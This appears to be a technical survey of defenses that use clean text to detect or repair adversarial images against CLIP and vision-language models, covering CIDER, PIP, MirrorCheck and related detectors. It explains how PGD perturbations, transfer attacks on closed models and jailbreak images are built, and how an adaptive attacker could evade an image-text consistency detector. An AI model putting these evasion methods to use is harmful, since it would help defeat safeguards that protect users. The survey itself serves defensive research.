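# Defenses that use clean text to detect or repair adversarial images

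## Adversarial images and the texts a defender can compare them with

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or an output the attacker chose. Such images first drew attention as a weakness of image classifiers, but they also work against vision-language models, which take an image, usually with text, and answer in text or score how well the two match. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave the captioning model BLIP-2 a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado, and it captioned the picture correctly. After they changed the pixels slightly, BLIP-2 described a pencil drawing of a sports car.

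The attacker in this example did not change any text, so a defender can compare the text with the image. If a user asks about the armchair in a picture that the model processes as a car, the question conflicts with the model's interpretation of the image. A defender can measure this conflict or use the text to help correct the interpretation. Both methods need clean text, meaning text that the attacker has not influenced. Some text that seems independent is not clean, because a model generated it from the attacked image.

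### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The change to the pixels is called the perturbation, and finding one is an optimization problem. The attacker starts with an image x, its correct label y, and a loss L that grows as the model's output gets worse. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The perturbation budget ε is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most four levels.

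The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so that every value moves by the full step α. The projection Π then clips any value that has left the budget. With α = 1/255 and ε = 4/255, a pixel value of 120 whose gradient stays positive goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and remains there. (The attacker is climbing the loss here. The "descent" in the name refers to the same loss with its sign reversed.)

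Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks using the same loss would not do much better, but an attacker who faces a defense may need a different loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the choice of loss the key component of an attack on a defense.

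An untargeted attack only has to make the output wrong, while a targeted attack has to produce an output that the attacker chose beforehand, such as the sports car. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) defines both with the same loss, which measures how improbable a given answer is under the model. The untargeted attacker raises the loss of the correct answer, and the targeted attacker lowers the loss of the chosen one. A defender who compares images with text should often find a targeted attack easier to notice, because it replaces the image's content with something specific that a text can contradict, whereas an untargeted attack may leave an answer that is wrong in one detail.

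Computing the gradient requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. An attacker with black-box access has neither, but can compute the perturbation on an openly available model, called a surrogate, and rely on it transferring to the target model. If the service permits many queries, the attacker can also estimate a gradient from how the answers change. Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches and did better than with transfer alone.

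Adversarial images also transfer to commercial models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, optimized images against several open encoders at once and got closed models to describe the attacker's target. Steering a closed model toward a subject is evidently easier than controlling its exact description, so success depends heavily on how close the description has to be. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that counts only responses with a similarity to the target of at least 0.9, and its attack succeeded in 3.3% to 15.0% of cases on that test, depending on the model.

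### How CLIP matches images with texts

Most defenses that use text rely on CLIP or a model built like it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into an embedding, a vector with a fixed number of entries. Training raised the cosine similarity between the embeddings in true pairs and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

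This lets CLIP classify images into classes it wasn't trained to separate, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes each resulting sentence. CLIP computes the similarity between the image's embedding and each sentence's embedding, then multiplies the similarities by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. The softmax function converts the results into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

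Take a photo of a cat and three classes. The similarities below are invented, and the factor is 100.

| Text | Similarity, clean image | Probability | Similarity, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a cat. | 0.27 | 95% | 0.22 | 5% |
| A photo of a dog. | 0.24 | 5% | 0.25 | 95% |
| A photo of a car. | 0.18 | under 1% | 0.18 | under 1% |

Changing one similarity by 0.05 and another by 0.01 reverses the answer. The three text embeddings stay the same and only the image's embedding moves, so a defender can use the texts as fixed reference points. But an attacker can also optimize an image to match one of these texts, and can make it match more closely than a picture made from the text. With one version of CLIP, Zhao and colleagues measured an average similarity to the attacker's target text of 0.142 for unrelated photos, 0.313 for pictures that an image generator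 had made from that text, and 0.570 for photos they had perturbed to match it directly. A high similarity therefore does not prove that the image shows what the text describes.

CLIP's image encoder is also used outside classification, to process images in many multimodal language models (chat models that accept images). Malik and colleagues found that an adversarial perturbation does its damage mainly in that encoder, even when the attacker has optimized the perturbation through both the encoder and the language model.

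### Five origins of text

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model with every defense, stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Defenses that rely on clean text assume that the attacker can change the image within the budget ε but cannot change the text. Zhao and colleagues impose the same restriction on their attacker. The texts available to a defender under this restriction differ as follows.

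| Text | Who writes it | Can an image-only attacker influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's query | The user | No |
| Fixed text, such as class names or a bank of prompts | The defender, in advance | No, though the image may affect which entry a method selects |
| A caption by the attacked model | The model under attack | Yes |
| A caption by a second model | Another model | Yes, as far as the attack transfers |
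| Captions of altered copies | Usually the model under attack | In part |

The query is clean only if the user and the attacker are different people. In a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model produce content its developers have ruled out, they are often the same person. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares the image with a query of this kind, which the attacker may have written. The detector can still work because it looks for traces of the harmful request in the image, but the query then serves as a sample of the attacker's intent rather than an honest description. Even a clean query may be useless if it fits every picture equally well, as does "What is the content of this image?", the default question in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

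The defender chooses fixed text before seeing the image, so no image can change its wording. The text doesn't have to describe the image. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) picked the arbitrary phrase "a white teapot" and edited CLIP's weights so that attacked images, whatever they show, produce a strong response along a direction derived from that phrase.

A defense that uses only clean text can still select the wrong text for an image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) adapted an older defense that pulls each image toward the class text it already matches best. After a successful attack, that text names the wrong class. The method classified 12.01% of attacked images correctly, compared with 2.70% for CLIP without a defense. The wrong selection is a plausible reason for the small gain, but the paper did not test this. Fixed text is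 also seldom secret, since the usual attack on CLIP computes its loss from the same class names that the classifier uses.

A caption written by the attacked model reflects the attack, so it cannot serve as a clean reference. BLIP-2 wrote the sports car caption, for example, but the attacker determined its content. Such a caption can still serve as evidence that the image is adversarial. The detector MirrorCheck uses it this way, generating a new image from the caption and comparing that image with the input.

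How much a second captioner helps depends on what it shares with the first. Malik and colleagues locate the damage in the image encoder, so a second model with the same encoder is likely to fail too, even if its language model is entirely different. A model with an unrelated encoder is safer, but the transfer attacks on commercial models show that it can also be fooled. As a baseline, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) showed each image to five vision-language models, including the attacked one, and raised an alarm when their answers diverged. Accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.70 on test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, where guessing gives 0.5. This may be because the attacks transferred to the other models, or because the models describe even clean photos differently.

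A defender can have the same model caption several altered copies of an image and compare the captions. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) crops, masks, blurs or compresses a suspect image to make ten copies, and has the model caption each one. A perturbation that fits exact pixel values tends to lose part of its effect under such changes. The captions then differ, and Kadvil and colleagues observe that what they have in common stays tied to the true content. The alterations weaken the attacker's influence but do not remove it, since every copy still contains remnants of the perturbation. An attacker can also prepare for alterations by optimizing the perturbation across them. Jia and colleagues vary brightness and color balance while they compute the perturbation, and M-Attack, one of the attacks in the VALD experiments, includes crops.

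### What a defense does with the text, and how to score it

A defender can use a text to flag an image as adversarial, to repair it, or to answer without it. When the detector of Xu and colleagues flags an image, it refuses the request. Repair changes the image or its embedding so that the model processes it correctly again. One method is a counterattack, a second small perturbation that the defender computes to undo the attacker's. In the last stage of VALD, a language model receives only the captions, not the image, and writes the final response from what they have in common. Some systems combine these uses. Wang and colleagues, for example, repair only the images they have flagged, which leaves most clean images unchanged.

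The main measure of repair is robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly. Clean accuracy is the same share for unattacked images. Xing and colleagues found that CLIP had an average clean accuracy of 61.51% on 16 datasets. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 2.70%, and a budget of 4/255 reduced it to 0.09%. Wang and colleagues, also using 16 datasets and a budget of 1/255, report robust accuracy of 1.0% without their defense and 52.3% with it.

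A reader needs both robust and clean accuracy, because a method can improve one while reducing the other. In tests by Xing and colleagues, TeCoA, which retrains CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, reached a robust accuracy of 26.54%, but its clean accuracy fell to 40.25%. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. A stronger attack can only lower it, so every reported value is an upper limit on the defense's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

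A detector computes a score for each image, often a consistency score such as the cosine similarity between image and text, and flags the image when the score crosses a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that passed 95% of the clean images they used to set it, a false positive rate of 5%, and their detector then caught 79.69% of attacked inputs.

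All these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs within the threat model and with knowledge of the defense, after the defender has completely specified it. White-box access to the model does not make an attack adaptive. In their main tests, Xing and colleagues give the attacker CLIP's weights and gradients but no knowledge of the repair step. Malik and colleagues test their own image transformations against an attacker with the same knowledge but call the setting black-box, so a reader can learn little from the label alone.

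Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows the whole defense, except for small secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract. They consider tests against unaware attackers very limited in use. Tramèr and colleagues warn that adaptive tests can also be weak. They used known techniques to circumvent all thirteen published defenses they examined, nearly all of which came with an adaptive evaluation.

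An adaptive attacker can target a detector that compares image and text by adding a loss term that rewards a high consistency score, then running PGD as before. If the detector is a CLIP-like model with public weights, an attacker who knows the text can compute that term's gradient. The two loss terms may conflict, because the image has to agree with a true text and still produce a false answer. Only experiments can determine how often one small perturbation can do both.

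## Detecting an attack by comparing the image with the query or with fixed text

The method that takes the least compute is to calculate the CLIP similarity between the image and a text and compare it with a threshold. How well this works depends on the text. The model's answer is the most convenient choice because it always exists and usually describes the picture, but the attacker controls it. Other detectors use the user's query, or fixed questions and prompts that may be unrelated to the picture.

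### Scoring the image against the model's answer

As a baseline for their detector MirrorCheck, Fares and colleagues tried to detect attacks using the CLIP similarity between each input image and the text the attacked model produced from it. Across seven vision-language models and four attacks, accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.62, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

The main reason is probably that the answer changes along with the image. If CLIP's encoder reacts to the perturbed armchair image much as BLIP-2's did, CLIP also places the image near the words "sports car", and the caption passes the check. Zhao and colleagues found that attacked images can even score higher than clean ones.

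MirrorCheck uses CLIP image encoders to compare the input with the generated image, and its accuracy depends on which encoder it uses. In one test, the ViT-B/32 encoder gave attacked images a higher average similarity (0.807) than clean ones (0.750), and accuracy fell to 0.366, well below guessing. With four other CLIP encoders, accuracy against the same attack was 0.874 to 0.916. The attacker had most likely computed the perturbation on ViT-B/32. A defender should therefore avoid scoring images with the encoder inside the protected model, or with a public one that attackers are likely to choose as a surrogate.

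Image-text similarities are imprecise even without an attack, so a different encoder would not solve everything. Fares and colleagues decided against comparing image and caption directly because earlier research had found that image-text models handle positional relationships and verbs poorly and treat a sentence much like a bag of words. A model with this weakness barely distinguishes "a dog chasing a man" from "a man chasing a dog". An untargeted attack that changes only such a relation would hardly affect the similarity score.

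Some answers, such as "two" or "yes", also fit too many pictures to be a useful check. In the MirrorCheck comparison, three of the four models that answered questions instead of writing captions had the lowest accuracies (0.51 and 0.52). Such answers may explain the low accuracies, but those models also faced partly different attacks.

### CIDER and the change in similarity after denoising

CIDER, the jailbreak detector that Xu and colleagues published in 2024, compares the image with the user's query instead of the model's answer. It targets images that an attacker has optimized to make a model comply with a harmful request. Xu and colleagues reasoned that such an image must carry some of the request's content, which moves its embedding toward the query's.

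They first checked this on 40 harmful queries, five adversarial images and five clean photos. For a given query, the adversarial images were almost always more similar to it than the clean photos were. But the similarities varied so much from one query to the next that no cutoff separated the two groups well. Denoising the images gave a better signal, because it steadily lowered the adversarial images' similarity to the queries and changed the clean photos' similarity less.

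The detector therefore measures the drop and ignores the level:

1. It encodes the query and the image with the encoders of LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open vision-language model, and computes their cosine similarity.
2. It runs a diffusion-based denoiser, a generative model that removes noise in small steps, for 350 iterations and keeps a copy of the image after every 50.
3. It computes the similarity between the query and each copy, and subtracts it from the original similarity.
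4. If any of these differences exceeds a threshold τ, it refuses the request. Otherwise the protected model receives the original image and the query.

In an invented example, an adversarial image has a similarity of 0.20 to one query and 0.12 to another, and denoising lowers both by 0.04. A similarity cutoff of 0.15 would catch only the first case, while a threshold of 0.03 on the drop would catch both. The defense uses the denoised image only to measure the drop. When Xu and colleagues passed denoised adversarial images to the model, many still produced a jailbreak.

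CIDER needs no attacked images for calibration, because Xu and colleagues set τ on clean images paired with harmful queries. In the main test, CIDER detected just under 80% of 800 attacked pairs. These pairs were built from 160 queries, which implies only five different adversarial images. The detection rate was 81.37% with queries from another collection and 93.87% with images from a second attack, ImgJP. In the main test, CIDER reduced the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer from 60% to 0% on LLaVA and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4.

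Models protected by CIDER scored about 30% lower on MM-Vet, a benchmark of normal questions about pictures. Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause is CIDER's strict policy of refusing whenever it detects an attack. The threshold may contribute just as much, because the defender calibrates it on harmful queries paired with unrelated clean photos. Those pairs have little similarity for denoising to remove. But a normal question refers to things in the picture, which denoising can blur, so the similarity may fall by more than the threshold allows.

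CIDER was retested in two later papers, with very different results. Fares and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.87 on attacks that change captions and answers, far better than the direct CLIP score. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared CIDER with their own detector by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over six jailbreak attacks, CIDER reached 0.44 on LLaVA, 0.48 on CogVLM and 0.57 on Qwen2.5-VL.

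Four of those six attacks rephrase or restage the request without perturbing pixels, so CIDER was not designed to detect them. But it did no better on the other two. On VAJM, the attack used to make the adversarial images in CIDER's own main test, its AUROC was 0.30 on LLaVA, 0.43 on CogVLM and 0.72 on Qwen2.5-VL. A value of 0.30 means that similarity usually dropped more for clean inputs than for adversarial ones. This would be expected if the clean inputs paired pictures with questions about them, as MM-Vet does. A defender who still wants to use the drop in similarity should calibrate it on real users' queries.

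### Checking image, caption and query together

A query often contains little information about the picture, and a caption generated from an attacked image reflects the attack. Two newer systems combine queries and captions, although neither produces a simple consistency score.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) paraphrases the user's prompt, breaks it into smaller questions, and merges the answers, without any training. For captions, a language model receives the original one-sentence caption, a list of its claims, and a vision-language model's answers to sub-questions about the image. PDA checks up to five claims: the main subject, how many there are, the key object, the relation between subject and object, and the type of scene. The language model may rewrite the caption only if the answers pass a confidence test, and it then sets a flag marking a conflict. PDA is meant to correct the output,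 but a defender could also use the flag to detect attacks.

The sub-questions are useful because an attacker who optimized the image for one prompt may not have controlled the answers to others. But the model also answers the sub-questions from the attacked image, so if a targeted attack has moved the whole image embedding to "sports car", the model may well answer every one consistently about a car.

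*DefenSee* (2025) converts the image into a transcript, made up of a description and any words that character recognition finds, and has a language model judge it together with the user's request. To avoid refusing harmless requests, the system first compares the input with two small collections of image-text pairs, one clearly malicious and one clearly benign, which the defender has to assemble. It becomes active only if a similarity exceeds its threshold. The system checks for jailbreaks, so it would not flag the armchair that a model describes as a sports car, because nothing in that transcript is harmful.

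### An irrelevant question as a probe

Defenses can also detect an attack using text that doesn't describe the image. In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ask the model "Is there a clock?" about every image. They ignore the answer and examine the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word.

Zhang and colleagues' main test model, InstructBLIP with the language model Vicuna-7B, condenses every image into 32 tokens. When the model generates the first word of its answer, the detector records the attention on each image token in each of the 32 layers, keeping the largest value among the layer's attention heads. This yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per image. On clean images, yes/no questions produced a more regular pattern than questions about numbers or other matters, so the researchers chose a yes/no question. Attacked images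 disturbed the pattern, most visibly at a few particular tokens.

A linear support vector machine learns to separate the two patterns. Unlike CIDER, it needs attacked images for training. Zhang and colleagues attacked 5,000 photos from the COCO dataset using PGD with a budget of 8/255, targeting the language model's output. Each protected model needs its own classifier because models differ in their number of layers and attention heads. The defender also needs access to the attention weights, which rules out models available only through a commercial interface.

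On 1,000 clean and 1,000 newly attacked COCO images, the classifier caught 96.5% of the attacked ones and flagged 1% of the clean ones. It caught every attacked image when the attack aimed at the image encoder, a target not in its training data. It also transferred to Attack-Bard, a black-box attack developed against commercial chatbots, catching 98% to 100% of 200 attacked images, depending on the model.

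The size of the perturbation made a much bigger difference than the type of attack:

| Perturbation budget | Share of attacked images caught |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.2% |
| 4/255 | 82.8% |
| 8/255 (as in training) | 96.5% |
| 16/255 | 98.5% |

An attacker who can achieve their goal with a perturbation of 2/255 therefore gets past this classifier more than half the time, even without knowing it exists. Training on weaker attacks might help, but Zhang and colleagues used the same training data throughout this test.

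The false positive rate was 1% in the test with attacks on the language model and 10% in the test with attacks on the encoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch between the attacks in training and testing, but that cannot fully explain it, because false alarms come only from clean images. With the same classifier and clean images from the same source, the two rates should be about equal. On ImageNet photos the rate was 10% with both attacks, so a defender should plan for the higher value. Zhang and colleagues reduced it by adding two more irrelevant questions, "Is this in the United States?" and "Is this photo an action shot?", each with its own classifier. When an alarm required all three classifiers to agree, the rate on ImageNet fell to 5.7%, while the share of language-model attacks caught fell from 93.8% to 90.3%.

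### A profile of responses to seventy prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, apply the idea of a fixed probe to CLIP, which can score an image against any number of texts but doesn't answer questions. They use a bank of 70 general prompts in seven categories (animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant), separate from the class names that CLIP uses for classification. An attack on the classifier only has to raise the score of one wrong class, and the detector tests whether the attack has also changed the image's similarity to the general prompts.

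The 70 similarities form a vector s. The detector reduces it, with a few further measurements, to 43 numbers:

- **Category statistics (30 numbers).** For each category, the detector computes the sum of the positive similarities, the mean, the spread and the maximum. Two more numbers describe whether the response is concentrated in one category or scattered over several.
- **Prompt graph (8 numbers).** Each prompt has links to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings. Prompts with related meanings should respond alike, so the detector adds up Aᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)² over all linked pairs, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. The sum is large if, say, "dog" scores high and "wolf" low. Four numbers show whether such disagreements are confined to a few prompts, and three more measure how much s changes when each similarity moves a little toward the average of its neighbors.
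- **Clean-reference residuals (2 numbers).** For the two strongest categories, the detector computes (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m). Here s contains only the category's own similarities, m is their average over clean training images, and C is their covariance. The result is a squared distance from normal behavior that counts a deviation more heavily if clean images rarely vary in that direction.
- **Stability (2 numbers).** The detector makes three slightly altered copies of the image, using small shifts, mild blur and changes such as contrast. It measures how far the embedding and the 70 similarities move on average.

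The last number is the length of the image's embedding. As the paper defines it, the embedding has already been scaled to length 1, so this number is always the same and cannot help detect an attack. A small neural network with three hidden layers turns the whole profile into an alarm score. CLIP stays unchanged.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured what each group adds by training the network on different combinations of groups. The results below are for PGD attacks on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with the threshold set to give a false positive rate of 5%.

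| Features | AUROC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics only | 0.947 | 74.1% |
| With residuals | 0.953 | 76.5% |
| With prompt graph | 0.967 | 84.0% |
| With stability | 0.978 | 88.3% |
| All features | 0.987 | 92.9% |

The stability features contribute most, and one of the two compares image embeddings only with each other, using no text, so the detector's success is not due only to the prompts. The category statistics alone still catch about three quarters of the attacked images.

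Training the network requires both clean and attacked images, and the averages and covariances come from the clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested two situations. In the first, the defender knows the type of attack and trains a separate detector for each of five: PGD, MI-FGSM (a variant with momentum), CW (which searches for a small perturbation just sufficient to fool the model), AutoAttack (a standard automated suite) and Flow (which shifts pixels instead of recoloring them). In the second, the defender trains a detector only on PGD and tests it on the other four. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the attacks for three versions of the image encoder.

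| Dataset | Image encoder | Attack seen in training | Attack not seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 0.9858–0.9991 | 0.9035–0.9784 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/32 | 0.9768–0.9983 | 0.9240–0.9620 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 0.9853–0.9995 | 0.9206–0.9781 |
| STL-10 | ViT-B/16 | 0.9698–0.9948 | 0.9230–0.9852 |
| STL-10 | ViT-B/32 | 0.9538–0.9931 | 0.9170–0.9340 |
| STL-10 | ConvNeXt | 0.9838–0.9976 | 0.9013–0.9826 |
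| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 0.9815–0.9987 | 0.9656–0.9981 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | 0.9104–0.9917 | 0.9130–0.9280 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ConvNeXt | 0.9897–0.9995 | 0.9013–0.9900 |

The second situation is more realistic, and an AUROC of at least 0.90 throughout is a good result for it. But some of the unseen attacks are similar to PGD. MI-FGSM uses the same budget and number of steps, and the AutoAttack runs on Tiny-ImageNet used a simpler iterative mode. CW and Flow are harder tests of transfer, and most of the lowest values come from them. Each detector was also tested on the same dataset it was trained on, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on COCO and also tested it on ImageNet.

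A much simpler use of fixed text sometimes works as well as the trained detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried CLIP's highest class probability as the alarm score, which needs only the class names and a threshold. On Tiny-ImageNet with ViT-B/16, its AUROC was above 0.99 for all five attacks, and it beat the trained detector on four of them. On STL-10, its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the attack and the encoder. A defender with a fixed set of classes should try this score first and use the larger detector only if it does better on the defender's own images.

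The attacks in the table ignored the detector, and attacks that took it into account reduced the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.86. Where the attacks in the table had a perturbation budget, it was large, about 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 8/255 on STL-10. Xing and colleagues found that CLIP fails even at 1/255. A perturbation that small probably leaves a fainter trace in the response profile, as it does in PIP's attention patterns, so the values in the table may overstate how well the detector works against an attacker who changes the image no more than necessary.

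## Detecting an attack by regenerating the image from its caption

MirrorCheck, by Fares and colleagues, detects attacks by generating a picture from the attacked model's own caption and comparing it with the input. It needs no clean text. A true caption should produce a picture similar to the input, so a picture of something else suggests an attack.

### From the caption to the alarm

The detector works in four steps:

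1. The protected model captions the input image.
2. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the caption. In the main tests this was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open diffusion model, which ran for 50 steps and produced pictures of 512 × 512 pixels.
3. An image encoder, usually one of CLIP's, turns the input and the new image into embeddings.
4. The detector computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and flags the input if it is below a threshold τ.

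With F for the protected model, G for the generator and E for the encoder, the detector flags an image x if

cos( E(x), E(G(F(x))) ) < τ

None of these models needs extra training, but Fares and colleagues needed attacked images to set τ, because they chose the value that maximized the difference between the true and false positive rates on a validation set.

In the armchair example, the caption mentions a pencil drawing of a sports car, so the generator draws a sports car. The detector has no unattacked copy of the photo, so it compares the generated image with the attacked photo. The comparison reveals a mismatch only if the attack has fooled the captioning model but not the encoder E. If E also places the attacked photo near sports cars, the two embeddings agree and the detector accepts the photo.

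One test used UniDiffuser, a model that can both caption and generate images, with RN50, a convolutional version of CLIP's image encoder. Clean photos had an average similarity of 0.720 to the pictures generated from their captions, while attacked photos averaged 0.414. If the threshold were 0.57, a value invented for illustration and about halfway between these averages, a typical clean photo would pass by 0.15 and a typical attacked one would fall short by about as much. But similarities ranged from 0.241 to 0.931 for clean photos and from 0.118 to 0.872 for attacked ones, so any threshold would misclassify some images. With the threshold that Fares and colleagues chose, the detector classified 91.6% of the images correctly.

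The generator also starts from random noise, so the same caption produces a different picture on each run. The detector may therefore flag an image with a score near the threshold on one run and pass it on the next.

### Why compare an image with an image?

Fares and colleagues generate a picture from the caption to get around the tendency of image-text models to treat text as a bag of words. If the caption mentions a dog and a man, the generated picture has to place them somewhere. An image encoder can then compare that picture with the input without processing any text, so the defender can also use image-only encoders. Fares and colleagues tried two ImageNet classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-50.

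The extra step may not remove the weakness entirely, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder. Given "a man chasing a dog", it may well draw the dog chasing the man.

MirrorCheck did far better than the direct comparison of image and caption, whose accuracy never exceeded 0.62. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from generating a picture. The choice of encoder may explain part of the difference, because an encoder that the attack has not fooled should also score "sports car" as a poor match for a photo of an armchair.

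### The autoencoder interpretation

Fares and colleagues justify their method by comparing it to an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. An autoencoder trained on normal data usually reconstructs unusual inputs badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an input is abnormal. In MirrorCheck, the captioning model compresses the image into a caption, which serves as the code, and the text-to-image model reconstructs the image from the caption.

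In the notation of variational autoencoders, the captioning model defines q(z|x), the probability of each caption z given the image x, and the generator defines p(x|z), the probability of each image given the caption. An autoencoder's code z is usually a vector of continuous numbers, but here it consists of words. A low similarity between the input and output images corresponds to a large reconstruction error, which earlier detectors such as MagNet used as a sign of an attack.

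The comparison with autoencoders makes the method plausible but does not guarantee that it works. The two halves of an autoencoder are trained together to reproduce the input, whereas the captioning model and the generator were trained separately, and a caption leaves out most of the layout, colors and background. This is partly why even clean photos only reach a similarity of about 0.7. An autoencoder's reconstruction error may also come from the perturbation itself, while MirrorCheck depends on the perturbation's effect on the caption. If the caption is still accurate, the reconstruction is about as good as for a clean image, however unusual the pixels are. Fares and colleagues expect detection only when the attack changes the caption drastically.

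### Random generators, random encoders and noisy weights

An adaptive attacker, who knows the generator and the encoder, can optimize an image against them. The stochastic version of MirrorCheck, designed mainly to counter such attackers, picks the generator and the encoders at random and adds random noise to the encoders' weights. The detector discards each altered encoder after one use, so Fares and colleagues call it a one-time-use encoder. The amount of noise has to be limited because too much would stop the encoder from working.

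The following averages are for ViT-B/32, a transformer-based CLIP image encoder, with noise added to all its weights. The attack is the same for all of them.

| Noise level | BLIP, clean | BLIP, attacked | UniDiffuser, clean | UniDiffuser, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 0.728 | 0.478 | 0.751 | 0.804 |
| 0.001 | 0.741 | 0.506 | 0.755 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.872 |
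| 0.1 | 0.715 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.717 |

For BLIP, another captioning model, noise of 0.001 preserves most of the gap between clean and attacked images. Noise of 0.01 destroys the gap because the encoder then gives almost every pair of images the same similarity. Fares and colleagues recommend a noise level of at least 0.0001 but below 0.01. The encoder tolerates much more noise if only its last normalization layer is affected. In that case, BLIP's gap remained at a noise level of 0.5.

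### How well it detects ordinary attacks

The main tests used ImageNet photos and Zhao and colleagues' AttackVLM attack, with a budget of 8/255. For each photo, the target was a caption picked at random from the COCO dataset. AttackVLM has two variants. The transfer variant generates a picture of the target caption and uses 100 steps of PGD to pull the photo's embedding toward that picture's embedding in a surrogate encoder. The query variant refines the resulting image using the attacked model's answers.

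Each test set had 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. These are the results for the basic version with Stable Diffusion and RN50:

| Attacked model | Average similarity, clean | Transfer attack: similarity | Transfer attack: accuracy | Query attack: similarity | Query attack: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.720 | 0.414 | 0.916 | 0.421 | 0.925 |
| BLIP | 0.699 | 0.395 | 0.905 | 0.443 | 0.896 |
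| BLIP-2 | 0.712 | 0.439 | 0.882 | 0.409 | 0.920 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.652 | 0.389 | 0.841 | 0.448 | 0.807 |

Switching the generator to ControlNet, an extension of Stable Diffusion, and the encoders to those from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, raised accuracy on BLIP-2 to between 0.965 and 0.995.

Fares and colleagues first compared MirrorCheck with three older detectors, which they adapted from image classification. Feature squeezing, which compares the captions of the input and a simplified copy, had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.65. MagNet, which measures an autoencoder's reconstruction error, reached 0.51 to 0.85, and PuVAE, which uses a variational autoencoder, reached 0.50 to 0.80. In the smaller test that included them, MirrorCheck with RN50 beat all three in every case except the query attack on Img2Prompt, where PuVAE reached 0.78 and MirrorCheck 0.73.

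A later comparison added newer detectors and used the stochastic version, whose accuracy was as high as 0.99 on BLIP-2. But in 10 of the comparison's 12 rows, the stochastic version's accuracy equals the best result from 15 settings that Fares and colleagues had tested separately. A detector that picks its components at random should perform closer to the average of those settings, so these accuracies probably show what the best combination can achieve rather than what a defender can expect from a random one.

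On MiniGPT-4, a chat model that accepts images, accuracy was only 0.67. CIDER and JailGuard both reached 0.85 on that model. JailGuard compares the model's answers across altered copies of the input.

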